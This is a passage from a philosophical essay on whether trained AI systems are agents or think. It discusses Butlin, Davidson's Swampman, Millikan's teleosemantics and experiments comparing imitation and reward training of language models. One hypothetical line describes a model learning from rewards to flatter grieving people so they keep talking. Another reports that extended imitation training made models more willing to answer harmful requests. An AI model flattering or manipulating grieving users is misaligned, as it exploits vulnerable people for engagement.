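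The two programs differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose the expert sometimes carelessly took the coin, and the copying program learned to do so equally often. Taking the coin would be a mistake for the Q-learner, which would fall short of its goal, but not for the copying program, which would be doing exactly what its training shaped it to do.

This is a good reason to care about history when we ask what a system is for, but less clearly a good reason to deny that the copying program is an agent. If we decided to use the program to win points, we would give it a different standard, and taking the coin would be a mistake by that standard. Butlin would presumably say that the goal was ours and not the program's. But somebody also chose the Q-learner's reward and the rat's food.

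Butlin considers defining action by what happens just before it, such as the agent's reasoning at the time. He replies that this definition would have trouble separating AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But the two networks do differ in their present state. The numbers inside DQN estimate how much score will follow from each move, and anyone could compare them with the actual scores, while AlexNet's numbers don't correspond to any future reward. An observer could use this difference to distinguish the networks without their training records, though the method might fail with a program that stores only which moves to make and no estimates.

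Butlin also considers defining agents as things that can still learn from consequences. An untrained Q-learner would then already be an agent, and would stop being one when engineers froze its weights. He prefers to say that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they produce, and that they remain agents after they are frozen. The pianist who can no longer form lasting memories fares better on this view than under Ryle's remark about still learning. But if the door were bricked up, a frozen Q-learner would keep picking up the key in every round, and its goal of scoring points would be evident only from its past.

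### Language models

Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict the next word is not an agent. During this training, its predictions don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose a word for the sake of the words it would make possible, even if doing so would be useful when it later writes whole replies.

Reward changes this, though perhaps less than one might expect. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, with people judging its responses. Suppose such a model receives a request, writes a reply, gets a score and moves on to an unrelated request. If the whole reply is a single output, this resembles the slot machines, because nothing the model writes affects what it faces next. If each word is an output, the first word does affect what follows, and training can credit it for the score.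 Both descriptions fit the same training. Butlin treats single words as the outputs of next-word models, but whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program that compares complete sentences before choosing one. Whether a model like InstructGPT is an agent therefore seems to depend partly on how we count its outputs.

The verdict is clearer in longer exchanges. When the man writes that his cat has died, the model might ask what she was like. The question consoles him only a little, but his answer would let the model say something about this particular cat. If training scored whole conversations, the question could earn credit from the later condolence, as the key did from the door. If raters scored each message separately, it would earn credit only to the extent that they liked it. A model trained purely by imitation might ask the same question because people in its training text often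 did.

On Butlin's account, agency comes in degrees, so a model trained by both imitation and reward would be an agent to the extent that reward explains what it writes. Nobody can determine that extent from a single reply. Whether the two kinds of training produce measurable differences in behaviour is a separate, experimental question.

Butlin's account also has to deal with copies. He says his claims are about particular running systems, and that an output is an action only if the system producing it has been through the right kind of learning. But anyone who uses a commercial assistant is probably using one of many copies of the trained weights, and that copy was never in training. Read strictly, the account would imply that no such copy is an agent, even if the original was. It seems better to say that a copy inherits the original's status, because learning from consequences still explains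 why its weights are what they are, and moving a file to another computer shouldn't change whether the system is an agent.

But if one system can do the learning and another can be the agent, an agent doesn't need a developmental history of its own. Vera's pill might have reproduced connections that a pianist built over years of practice. Those connections would exist because of what they once achieved for someone else.

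### An agent need not understand

In Dretske's theory, thought and action begin together, because the bird's visual state comes to represent red pellets by taking control of its pecking. Butlin separates them by denying only that AlexNet acts. If AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, then by Dretske's standard it still thinks that a panda is in the picture. Someone who finds that absurd should conclude that Dretske's conditions are too weak for thought as well as for agency. Butlin's added condition, the ability to pass credit back from a door to a key, would not solve this problem, because that ability doesn't seem to be what AlexNet lacks as a thinker.

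An agent in Butlin's sense does not need much understanding either. The Q-learner does not understand what a key is. DQN reached human-level scores on Atari games, but it learned each game separately and lost its ability to play one when trained on another. Conversely, a model trained only on text might be able to explain why pianists pass the thumb under after the fourth note in F major, and to work out the fingering for a scale it had not encountered. It would then meet many of Hills's requirements for understanding without being an agent.

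When people ask whether a model can really console someone, Butlin's argument is relevant to whether the model was trying to. A model could learn from rewards that flattery keeps grieving people talking, and be an agent that understands very little about grief.

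## A duplicate with no past

The American philosopher Donald Davidson came up with the swamp replica that Butlin declines to call an agent. He presented it in a lecture in Los Angeles on 28 March 1986, according to *Retraction Watch*, a Language Log post about whether he took the idea from a comic book. The lecture came out in 1987 as "Knowing One's Own Mind".

In the story, Davidson is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp and greets Davidson's friends in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on the philosophy of language, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

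Davidson insists that there is one. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. When he makes the sound "house", he doesn't mean what Davidson meant by it, because he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it that meaning, or any other. The argument is roughly this:

1. What someone's words mean, and what his thoughts are about, depends on his past causal contact with things in the world.
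2. Swampman has had no such contact.
3. Therefore, his words mean nothing and he has no thoughts.

The first premise draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes like water. As *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* sets it out, you and your double on Twin Earth might know no chemistry and be exactly alike, yet your "water" would refer to H₂O and your double's to XYZ. Since nothing in your heads explains the difference, it seems to come from where each of you learned the word. Davidson allows, though, that someone could learn "moon" without ever seeing the moon, as long as some of her other words have a more direct connection with things.

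He also makes the conclusion less mysterious by comparing it to sunburn. Two patches of skin could be in exactly the same condition and only one be sunburned, because the sun caused the condition in only one of them. A doctor who examined only the skin couldn't tell which was which.

### What the duplicate can still do

Recognising or remembering something requires having encountered it before. Swampman can't remember a house he has never been to, however accurate his mental picture of it. The constitutive claim is therefore true of these capacities, but almost trivially, and that doesn't show that every capacity needs a history.

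Walking doesn't require a past. Swampman can walk and keep his balance in the mud, and we can describe how he does it without mentioning earlier events. He can walk to Davidson's house, though he can't return to it, because he has never been there. If Davidson played the piano, Swampman can press the same keys in the same order.

He is still worse off than Vera, who took the pill. She had no piano lessons, but she had lived among people and things for years, so her words and thoughts already had meaning before she took it. She can see a B flat in the score and think that it is a B flat. Swampman's finger goes to the same key when he looks at the score, but if Davidson is right, he has no thought about the note.

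### Functions that come from copying

The American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan had published a similar story in 1984, in which molecules in random motion happen to form your exact double. She denied that this double would have any beliefs, hopes or fears, but for a different reason. Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned with his replica's missing personal past, while she was more concerned with its missing ancestors.

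Her theory is a form of teleosemantics, which aims to explain representation. On this view, what a mental state is about depends on its function, which depends on a history of selection or learning. Papineau says in *Teleosemantics* that all representations have truth conditions. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris, for example, is true if he did and false if he didn't. It is hard to explain in physical terms how a brain state could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation.

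A toad shows how functions could help. When a toad sees something small and dark move past, its brain enters a state that makes its tongue snap. Like the chick that pecks at red things, the toad has this wiring because it helped earlier generations to eat. Their snaps usually caught flies, and they passed on the genes responsible. If a researcher flicks a black pellet past a toad, the pellet causes the state as reliably as a fly would. But the state helped the toad's ancestors only when there was food, so this time it is a mistake, just as a heart that stops pumping fails to do what hearts are for.

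*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes a sender that produces a sign and a receiver that uses it, which have evolved together. In the toad, these might be the visual system and the mechanism that controls the tongue. Nobody evolved a state specifically to represent Elvis, but Millikan also allows derived functions. A screwdriver can get the function of driving one particular screw from its user's intention, and a new belief can get its function from older machinery for forming beliefs.

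Swampman has no functions of either kind. Although he matches Davidson exactly, he wasn't copied from him. A scar on Davidson's chin would not have made Swampman any more likely to have one. Millikan says that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is. Because nothing determines whether he uses his brain correctly, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so, she concludes, he doesn't think.

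Millikan goes further than Davidson. She holds that an organ that focuses light for no purpose isn't an eye, so Swampman has no eyes. He still moves across the swamp as a walker would, but by the same reasoning his legs can't be defective, because they aren't supposed to do anything.

Millikan also explains why Swampman isn't human despite resembling people so closely. She calls a group a "real kind" if its members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few of them teaches you about the rest. Human beings are alike because they inherited copied genes that had to work together and survive selection. Swampman and Davidson are alike because of their inner structure, and from Swampman you could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which you couldn't infer from other people. But she argues that the narrowest kind that includes both you and Swampman is "physical object".

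One might object that if people generally salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts the inference but says it holds only by logic, since there is no causal connection between human traits and Swampman's. This may be a reason to leave Swampman out of a science of human beings, but it is a weaker reason to deny that he thinks. A psychologist who had spent years testing Davidson would find that all her results held for Swampman.

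### Is the verdict absurd?

Many philosophers think the verdict refutes the theory. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who, like Millikan, want to explain the mind in natural terms, and their main reason for not adopting teleosemantics was Swampman.

Jerry Fodor made the objection in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). He thought it obvious that Swampman believes that water is wet and that it is Wednesday. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but it would if he came across some. For Fodor, a thought is roughly about whatever would cause it in possible situations close to the thinker's actual one.

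Millikan replies that there is no principled way to say which situations count. Swampman might see his wife's sister Elise in the garden, take her for his wife and never find out. He might respond to a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland as he does to real ones, or fail to respond to his wife in a clever disguise. A theory can exclude these cases only by appealing to normal conditions, but what is normal for a person's concepts depends on how she learned them. Millikan says she can tell beeches from elms at some distance because she has trained herself to, and that Putnam can't, whereas Swampman has not trained himself to do anything.

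She is right that listing what would cause a thought doesn't settle which causes are mistakes. Fodor's restriction to nearby situations excludes XYZ on a distant planet, but not Elise, who is in the garden. Still, if water would make Swampman say "water" on thousands of occasions and gin on only a few, it seems reasonable to treat the gin cases as mistakes, even without an exact rule for counting the occasions.

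Other philosophers accept the verdict and try to explain why it seems absurd. Millikan, Karen Neander and David Papineau all did so in *Mind and Language* in 1996. According to *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, they hold that the case for historical theories is good enough to make the intuition about Swampman untrustworthy. Neander points out that biologists' definition of a species excludes Swampman from humankind, and thinks it is not philosophers' place to change it. Millikan answers that somebody still has to show why biologists' use of the word matters.

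Her own explanation is that four things normally occur together when a man thinks of his wife. He has evolved ancestors, he learned about her through contact with her or with people she has affected, his brain is wired in a certain way, and in his surroundings that wiring makes him respond to her. We have never had to decide which of these matters most. She compares this to a dispute described by the philosopher William James over whether a camper who circled a tree had gone around a squirrel that kept to the far side of the trunk, with its stomach towards him. "Going around" something can mean being north, east, south and west of it in turn, or being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Usually both happen together, so ordinary usage doesn't settle the squirrel's case.

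Millikan believes the dispute about Swampman is about more than words. But if her diagnosis discredits the feeling that Swampman obviously thinks, it also discredits Davidson's feeling that he obviously doesn't. Historical theories then need other support, such as their ability to explain error in toads and people. Denying that Swampman thinks also creates a practical problem. If he drove Davidson's car into a cyclist and lied to the police, it would be very hard to deny that he was responsible on the grounds that he had no thoughts at the time.

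### How soon could the duplicate mean something?

Davidson softens his position in a footnote, where he says that an accidental or artificial creature could think, but that Swampman needs time to acquire a causal history. After some months of drinking water and talking about it, he would mean water by "water". Some philosophers with historical theories reject even this, and *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* names Millikan and Neander among them. Millikan's 1996 paper suggests why. She thinks evolutionary history is needed to determine how a creature's learning fixes what it thinks about, and Swampman can't acquire that history by living longer.

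*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* argues that Swampman needn't wait for his words to have meaning. People often work out what someone means now from what she says later. If you moved to Twin Earth, your long past with H₂O would count against interpreting your "water" as XYZ. Swampman has no past to count against any interpretation, which is different from having a past in which he used "water" for nothing. So if he is going to apply "water" to water, we can say that he means water today.

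In the paper's next, harder case, a replica of Davidson appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. The replica could perhaps think about houses and toasters, because what makes something a toaster is mostly what it is for, but it couldn't think about the city of Berkeley. This result is sensible and suggests that how much history a thought needs depends on what the thought is about.

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes another way to reconcile the intuition with teleosemantics. It still requires a causal history, but the history must explain why a structure persists rather than why it first appeared. By that standard, Swampman's heart could have a function within minutes, since it is still there partly because it has been pumping. A brain connection he hasn't used yet might take longer to acquire one.

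The remaining reply is that meaning depends on history but ability doesn't. This fits most of what people want to say about Swampman, who walks well but has never met anyone he seems to recognise. But many abilities also involve meaning. Suppose he tells a friend whose cat has died, "I'm sorry. I know you loved her", and she feels better. He can console her on his first afternoon if that only takes making sounds that comfort her. But if it requires saying something about her cat, then on Davidson's view he can't, because "her" doesn't yet refer to anyone when he says it.

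### Two networks with the same weights

An engineer copies the weights of a trained language model onto a second computer. Elsewhere, a program fills a file of the same size with random numbers, and by chance every number matches the trained model's. If each weight takes 16 bits, the odds against matching even 100 weights are about 10<sup>482</sup> to 1, and a large model has billions of weights. But this case, like Block's machine, only needs to be conceivable.

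Given the same text and settings, the two networks assign the same probability to every possible next word by the same internal steps. They have the same capacities by the behavioural and process standards, but not by the historical one.

Millikan's account can treat the copied network and the chance network differently because it makes functions depend on copying. If training had left one of the original model's weights at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the copied network would also have 0.3, while the chance network would still have 0.2. Training kept the original's weights because of what they did, and the engineer copied them because the model worked. The copied network can therefore have functions even though it was never trained, just as a toad can have functions because of flies it never encountered. The chance network has no functions. By allowing copies to have functions, Millikan's account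 avoids a problem for Butlin's, which seemed to exclude copies of an agent.

The two networks differ in what counts as a mistake. Suppose both answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If training gave the original the function of answering correctly, the copied network has failed to do what it is for, but the chance network hasn't failed at anything. A reader could still call its answer false, but she could say the same of letters that happened to form that sentence.

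If Millikan is right, the constitutive claim is true of what these networks' internal states are about. But an engineer who wanted to know whether the copied network would give dangerous advice could learn just as much by testing the chance network.

The account has the awkward consequence that copying a file can create new functions without changing any of its numbers. Suppose someone finds the chance file, notices that it answers questions well, and copies it for that reason. The copies exist because of what the file did, so they have functions that it lacked at first. This is acceptable as an account of what something is for, since a stone can also become a doorstop without changing. But if a network could begin to think because someone decided to copy it, with nothing changing inside it, then "thinking" in this sense isn't what most people are asking about when they wonder whether a machine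 thinks.

### Selection for tracking the world or for predicting text

The copied network can inherit only the functions that training gave the original. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation, including the teleosemantic one. Training tends to keep weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness. Mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower error, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

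That may be enough for functions, but representation needs more. For example, a pattern of activity might occur when a text is about Paris and make the word "Seine" more probable. Training would have kept this pattern because it reduced the error, but the pattern could have done that by tracking the city, or only by tracking which words tend to appear near "Paris".

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. It must stand in the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions without senses or a body. The first is easier to meet, since Paris affected the people who wrote about it, and their writing affected the model. *Large language models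 and linguistic intentionality* (2024) observes that people, too, are connected to Aristotle only through texts and testimony.

Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that next-word training favours the most probable continuation of the preceding words, even if it is false or makes no sense. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a Millikan-style theory to embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a network, and concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly holds that the internal states of whole models trained only on next-word prediction represent statistics about which words occur together.

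Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting text. They make the same comparison with evolution as Keller and Eisenmann. They also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained small programs, called probes, to guess from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity to correspond to a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

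*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that people who call a model a next-word predictor, and not just a number cruncher, do so because of what its training rewards. It argues that similar reasons should lead us to go a little further and describe the model as more than a next-word predictor.

The Othello result is good evidence that next-word training can produce more than a list of familiar sequences. It is less useful for deciding whether the training produces a model of the world or only of the text, because the moves so far determine the position. The probes may have found a model of the board or a useful summary of the text, and in this case there may be no difference.

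Toads had to live on what they caught, so if small, dark, moving things had stopped being food, selection would have stopped favouring toads that snapped at them. Next-word training depends on the world only through what people write. If the Seine had changed course and nobody had written about it, training would have been the same, and if every writer had put the Seine in Madrid, training would have favoured "Madrid".

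A defender of Goldstein and Levinstein can reply that the real river is still part of the explanation, since a pattern learned from one writer helps to predict another largely because both wrote about the same city. This is a good reply when writers are right. But suppose most of them repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. If a model's function is to track facts about brains, it makes a mistake by giving the myth a high probability, yet next-word training would reward it for doing so. At this stage, then, its states are better described as tracking what people write about the world.

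Further training may change their function. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to agree that next-word training alone may not connect a model with the world in the right way. They suggest that fine-tuning, the later training on human preferences, gives the model the task of matching its outputs to how things are. They also think some prompts can set a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next word. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* also holds that fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

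*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* counters that fine-tuning only redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. If every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, "Canberra" would indeed get a low score. But a pupil whose teachers all believed this would also lose marks for "Canberra", and we wouldn't say that her thoughts were about her teachers' beliefs rather than Australia. The objection is also weaker when the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a model's program is scored on whether it runs.

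*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* bases the model's function on its designers' intention that it answer questions with true sentences. This would avoid the dispute about training, but the function would be borrowed from the designers, like the screwdriver's. Someone could presumably give the chance network the same function by using it to answer questions.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the teleosemantic approach. He argues that only organisms connect with the world in the relevant way, through encounters that matter to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but doesn't create it. On this view, changing what training selects for wouldn't give a network that connection. Swampman seems better placed than either network, because he will soon be cold and hungry and what he encounters will matter to him.

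These arguments all concern what goes on inside a model, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* also applies Millikan's theory to words. English speakers have copied the word "cat" from one another for centuries because it was useful for talking about cats, so the word has a function of its own. A trained model's words come from that practice, by way of its training text. In its reply that it is sorry about the man's cat, "cat" could therefore mean what it means in English even if nothing inside the model is about cats. The chance network would print the same three letters, but they wouldn't come from anybody's use of the word.

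## Experiments on what imitation training produces

The copied network and the chance network have identical weights, so comparing them can't show whether different sources usually lead to different inner workings. To test this, an experimenter could take two identical learners, have one copy examples while the other learns from results, and then give both a new problem. Computer scientists have run versions of this experiment, and psychologists have made rougher comparisons with children. The learners nearly always also differ in some other way, which makes the results harder to interpret.

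### Two ways to learn Go

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes two programs that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, using the same neural network design for both. DeepMind trained the first to predict the next move in recorded games between amateurs. The second, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing against itself.

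In each position, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. This search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Training then shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves chosen by the search, and its estimates of who is winning towards the actual result of the game. The next search uses the improved network, so it finds even better moves.

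After three days of training, both networks faced positions from professional games. The human-trained network's favourite move matched the professional's in 54.3% of them, and AlphaGo Zero's in 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero had been beating the human-trained player since its first day. (The paper's text adds that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but its table gives that network the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

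Human beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. It also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and came to prefer variations that nobody had known. So the two sources produced players with different strengths and habits, as the causal claim predicts.

It is harder to say which part of the source was responsible. AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games of rising quality, while the other network had only amateurs to learn from. And AlphaGo Zero's network was imitating too. Suppose that the search gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. Leaving aside the part of training that concerns who wins, the network's error is:

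error = −(0.7 ln p(A) + 0.3 ln p(B))

This is the same error used in next-word training, except that the search replaces the recorded text as the target. AlphaGo Zero differs in that it imitates an improved version of its own play, and the results of its games affect what it imitates next.

The design of the network also mattered a great deal. Silver's team trained four designs on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games and measured their strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Changing the type of layer added more than 600 points, and using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions added about 600 more. By comparison, AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but also had human games and hand-chosen features, finished 327 points behind the final AlphaGo Zero.

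### Outplaying the people in the record

Silver and colleagues warned that human data may limit how well a system that copies it can perform. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that this limit can be higher than the level of the best player in the data. They trained small language models on records of online chess games, written as strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

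The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, outplaying the players they learned from, but only when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how a model chooses among its predictions, close to zero. At that setting, a model almost always picks the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose that three weak players each find the right move in a certain position 40% of the time and otherwise play a blunder, a different one for each player. A model that predicts their play perfectly gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. If it picks moves in those proportions, it blunders as often as the players do, but if it always picks the most likely move, it never blunders in that position.

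Zhang's team proved that, in their simplified setting, a model that copies its sources perfectly can't beat the best of them at the normal sampling temperature, because its results are an average of theirs. At a low temperature, it acts like a majority vote, which helps most when the sources make different mistakes. In the positions common enough to compare, stronger players varied less in their choice of move, which may be why the third model never got past 1500.

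The advantage came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on the weakest players raised the share of its moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, but raised its average chance of winning by only about two percentage points. The weights were identical at both settings, so they already contained the knowledge needed for the better play.

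These results show that a copier can do more than anyone in its training data could. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that copying leads to new ideas. The voting removes errors, but the paper offers no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert couldn't find. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are a better example of invention, and they came from search and self-play.

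### When the rules change

A harder test than chess at a lower temperature is a task that differs from the one the models trained on. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using an 11-billion-weight language model that can also take in pictures. After next-word training and then some initial imitation training (SFT), one copy of the model continued with imitation and the other switched to training by reward (RL), with the same amount of computing.

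The model learned two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, with the jack, queen and king all worth 10. In a navigation task, it followed directions through real streets by choosing compass points such as "northeast". The researchers then changed the rules and stated the new ones in the instructions. The jack, queen and king were now worth 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to use "left" or "slightly right" instead of compass points.

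| Task under the new rules | Before the two copies diverged | After training by reward | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are the share of hands solved, and the street figures are the share of correct steps. Imitation made the model worse in every row, and also when the rules stayed the same and only the appearance changed. A model that scored 23.6% on red cards scored 41.2% after training by reward on black cards, and 13.7% after training by imitation on black cards.

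Chu's team concluded that imitation training produces memorisation while reward training produces generalisation, but two of their other findings complicate this. Every run that used reward without imitation first failed, because the model's output rambled and the scoring program couldn't find an answer to score. The reward-trained model also got several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a program on what had gone wrong. With up to ten attempts, its score on the changed card game rose by about six percentage points, but with only one it rose by less than half a point. Much of the improvement may have come from the chance to make a mistake and correct it.

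The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% on the street navigation task suggests that the model had forgotten how to find its way, but Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with new ones, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As in the earlier study, success with new instructions usually fell to nearly zero.

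Lin's team then built a fake version of the test, in which they told the models to answer in numbers but accepted only the old words as correct. Models that had been failing now did almost as well as on the original puzzle. They could still solve Sokoban, but they were ignoring the instructions and answering in the old words. One of the two models tested on cards did the same, while the other had kept some of its ability to follow new instructions.

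The explanation resembles Wittgenstein's point about the first four squares. If a jack is worth 10 in every training example, "a jack is worth 10" and "a jack is worth whatever the instructions say" fit the examples equally well. To rule out the first, the researchers varied the instructions. In Sokoban, they replaced the four commands with random words in every example and stated what each word meant. The models then handled new commands much better and did badly on the fake test, as they should.

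This greatly weakens the claim that imitation can only memorise, but it doesn't make imitation and reward training equivalent. In Chu's experiment, the reward-trained model was also trained on only one set of rules, yet it improved under the new ones. So when the examples are narrow, knowing which method was used helps predict how a model will handle a new case. Nobody has shown that fixed instructions also explain the collapse on the street-navigation task, though it looks very similar.

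### How much an imitator can learn

Varying the instructions wasn't enough for harder puzzles. Models that had learned only the right move for a six-by-six grid with one box did much worse on a ten-by-ten grid or with two boxes. They did much better when Lin and colleagues gave them examples with the reasoning written out. With both varied instructions and written-out reasoning, they matched or beat models trained by reward on these tasks.

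The written reasoning had come from a model trained by reward on the same puzzles. The researchers took 16 of its answers to each problem and threw away the wrong ones. Their imitators were therefore in much the same position as Butlin's second program, which copies a player that learned from results. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement to imitation alone. But it also means that a capacity can pass from a learner trained on results to one that imitates it and still work in new cases, as Tom's multiplication did when he got it from his teacher.

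Other researchers trained models first by imitation and then by reward. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used a variant of the card game and found that reward could restore much of what imitation had damaged. One model's success rate in new cases rose from 8.97% to 15.38%, and another's from 17.09% to 19.66%. If imitation had gone on too long, reward no longer helped. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that reward rarely took a model beyond the best point it had reached during imitation. On this evidence, reward sometimes recovers a general ability that the model once had and lost.

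The results from 2026 are mixed. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training with reward after imitation improved performance on DNA and protein problems, especially those outside the range of the training examples. Accuracy on unfamiliar DNA problems rose by about five percentage points, and most of that gain came early. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images, accepts that reward has an advantage but tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for imitation.

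Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier experiments had stopped imitation training too soon. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 solutions to maths problems, with the reasoning written out. After one pass through the examples, the model was much better at maths but had gained little elsewhere and had got worse in some areas. After eight passes, it had recovered and was also better at coding and science than before training, though the examples covered neither.

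The content of the examples made a large difference. These are the model's scores after imitating various sets:

| Examples imitated | Competition maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths solutions with full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions, summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| A simple number game with full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
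| Lower-quality maths solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

Training a model on examples of reasoning about a number game improved its competition maths far more than training it on summaries of real maths solutions did. Ren's team suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking a result or going back when an approach fails. Smaller models trained on the same examples gained little or got worse, and tended to write more. They seem to have copied the style of careful reasoning without learning what makes it useful.

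Repetition also helped. With the number of training steps held constant, a model that went through 2,500 examples eight times scored 59.9% on science, compared with 46.8% for one that went through 20,000 examples once. More drill thus improved results on material the model had never practised, although Ryle linked drill with mere habit. But the same training also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially when the examples included the reasoning.

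This conflicts with the advice to stop imitation training before it does damage. The card game and the long maths solutions are very different material, which may partly explain the disagreement. Knowing only that a model learned by imitation isn't enough to predict whether more imitation training will help.

### Giving the imitator as many examples

In most comparisons, the reward-trained model also sees far more solutions than the imitator. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on maths and tested them on 12 sets of other reasoning problems. The reward-trained model wrote eight solutions to each question during training, while an imitator usually gets one. Reward training raised the average score on the other problems from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitators given one correct solution per question did about as well as the reward-trained model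 on maths but worse on the other problems overall.

The researchers then evened things up in stages:

- With as many correct solutions as the reward-trained model had produced, about 39,000, imitation came close to matching it.
- With all the solutions, including some 98,000 that reached the wrong answer, imitation did as well as reward.
- With a mixture in which 90% of the solutions came from the reward-trained model and 10% from a larger model, imitation did better than reward.

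Hou's team point out that many wrong solutions contain correct steps, which may explain why copying them helps. The larger sets also include more of the rare methods. Another language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, most of them rare. Imitators trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often and solved more problems with them. This finding depends on the sorting model's labels, so it is weaker evidence than the scores.

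A mathematical result in the same paper suggests why rare methods matter. A very simplified network trained by reward learns all the correct methods about equally well, because each earns the reward, while one trained by imitation learns them in proportion to how often they occur. If a question has K methods, the imitation-trained network can do badly on new problems that need a method occurring less than 1/K of the time, but it does as well as the reward-trained network on problems that need a common method. Real language models are much more complicated, so the result only illustrates how the difference could arise.

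The averages also include some strange scores. On one planning test, an imitator with one solution per question scored 58.0, ahead of the reward-trained model's 50.1. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the reward-trained model scored 45.7, and an imitator that had copied the larger model scored 1.1. Questions on that test usually have ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 10. A score of 1.1 probably means that the scoring program couldn't read the format of most answers. As with the fake Sokoban test, a very low score in a new case needn't mean that the ability is missing.

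The best imitators still got most of their examples from the reward-trained model. These experiments show that imitation can give a network a widely useful capacity, but they leave open whether people could do without learning from consequences altogether, because somebody or something had to discover the solutions worth copying.

### What is inside the network

Performance in new cases is indirect evidence about inner organisation. In very small networks, researchers can look directly.

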